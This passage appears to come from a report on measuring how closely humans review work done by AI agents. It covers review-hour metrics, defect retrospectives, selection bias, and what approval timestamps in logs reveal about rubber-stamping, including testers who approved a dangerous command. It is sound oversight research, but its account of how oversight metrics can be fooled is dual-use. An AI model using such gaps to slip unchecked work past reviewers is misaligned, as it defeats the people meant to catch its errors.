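Time allocation could be misleading if a company used it alone. In the example, review time doubles from 50 to 100 hours a week, which looks like more oversight, but the share of changes that anyone reads falls to a quarter. To detect this, an analyst has to compare review hours with the amount of work that needs checking. Chan and colleagues also recommend using the metrics in combination.

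The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap. A company would randomly select code changes, data analyses and records of training runs, then note what kind of human review each one had and how much AI helped with it. It would also record any defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. If defects became more common while the level of review stayed the same, the work would need more oversight than before.

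Comparing levels of review is harder because people review the riskiest work most closely. Suppose 6% of changes to training code are faulty and careful review catches half of the faults, so 3% of the changes go in with a defect. Changes to plotting scripts get only a glance, but just 1% of them go in with a defect. Someone comparing the two rates could wrongly conclude that careful review makes code worse. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which changes of the same type get a full review, although few would want to do that with their most important code.

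### What a review looks like in a log

The categories in these retrospectives also depend on knowing what kind of review took place. Chan and colleagues note that one company might count a quick glance as human review and another only a detailed audit. Even within a company, both usually look the same in the log: the agent finishes, some time passes, and the person approves the change.

Timestamps can sometimes rule out careful reading. Someone who approves a 1,500-line change after 90 seconds can't have read it properly, since that would mean reading 1,000 lines a minute. But if they approve it after 40 minutes, they may have studied every line or been away from their desk. A careful review is more likely if editor data shows that they opened the changed files, or if their prompts include a precise question about one of them. However, people also scroll through files without taking them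 in, and some of the best reviewers may ask nothing because they found nothing wrong.

Logs can give an upper limit on how much careful review took place. An analyst can count the changes that reviewers approved too quickly to have read, and treat the rest as possibly reviewed. A rising share of these fast approvals would be a clear warning, but a low share would be only mildly reassuring, particularly if employees knew the company was measuring it and could wait before clicking.

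In an ordinary log, the 910 Anthropic testers who approved a dangerous command would look like the users who approve 97% of their prompts every day. The researchers could identify the mistake because they had chosen the command and knew the right answer.
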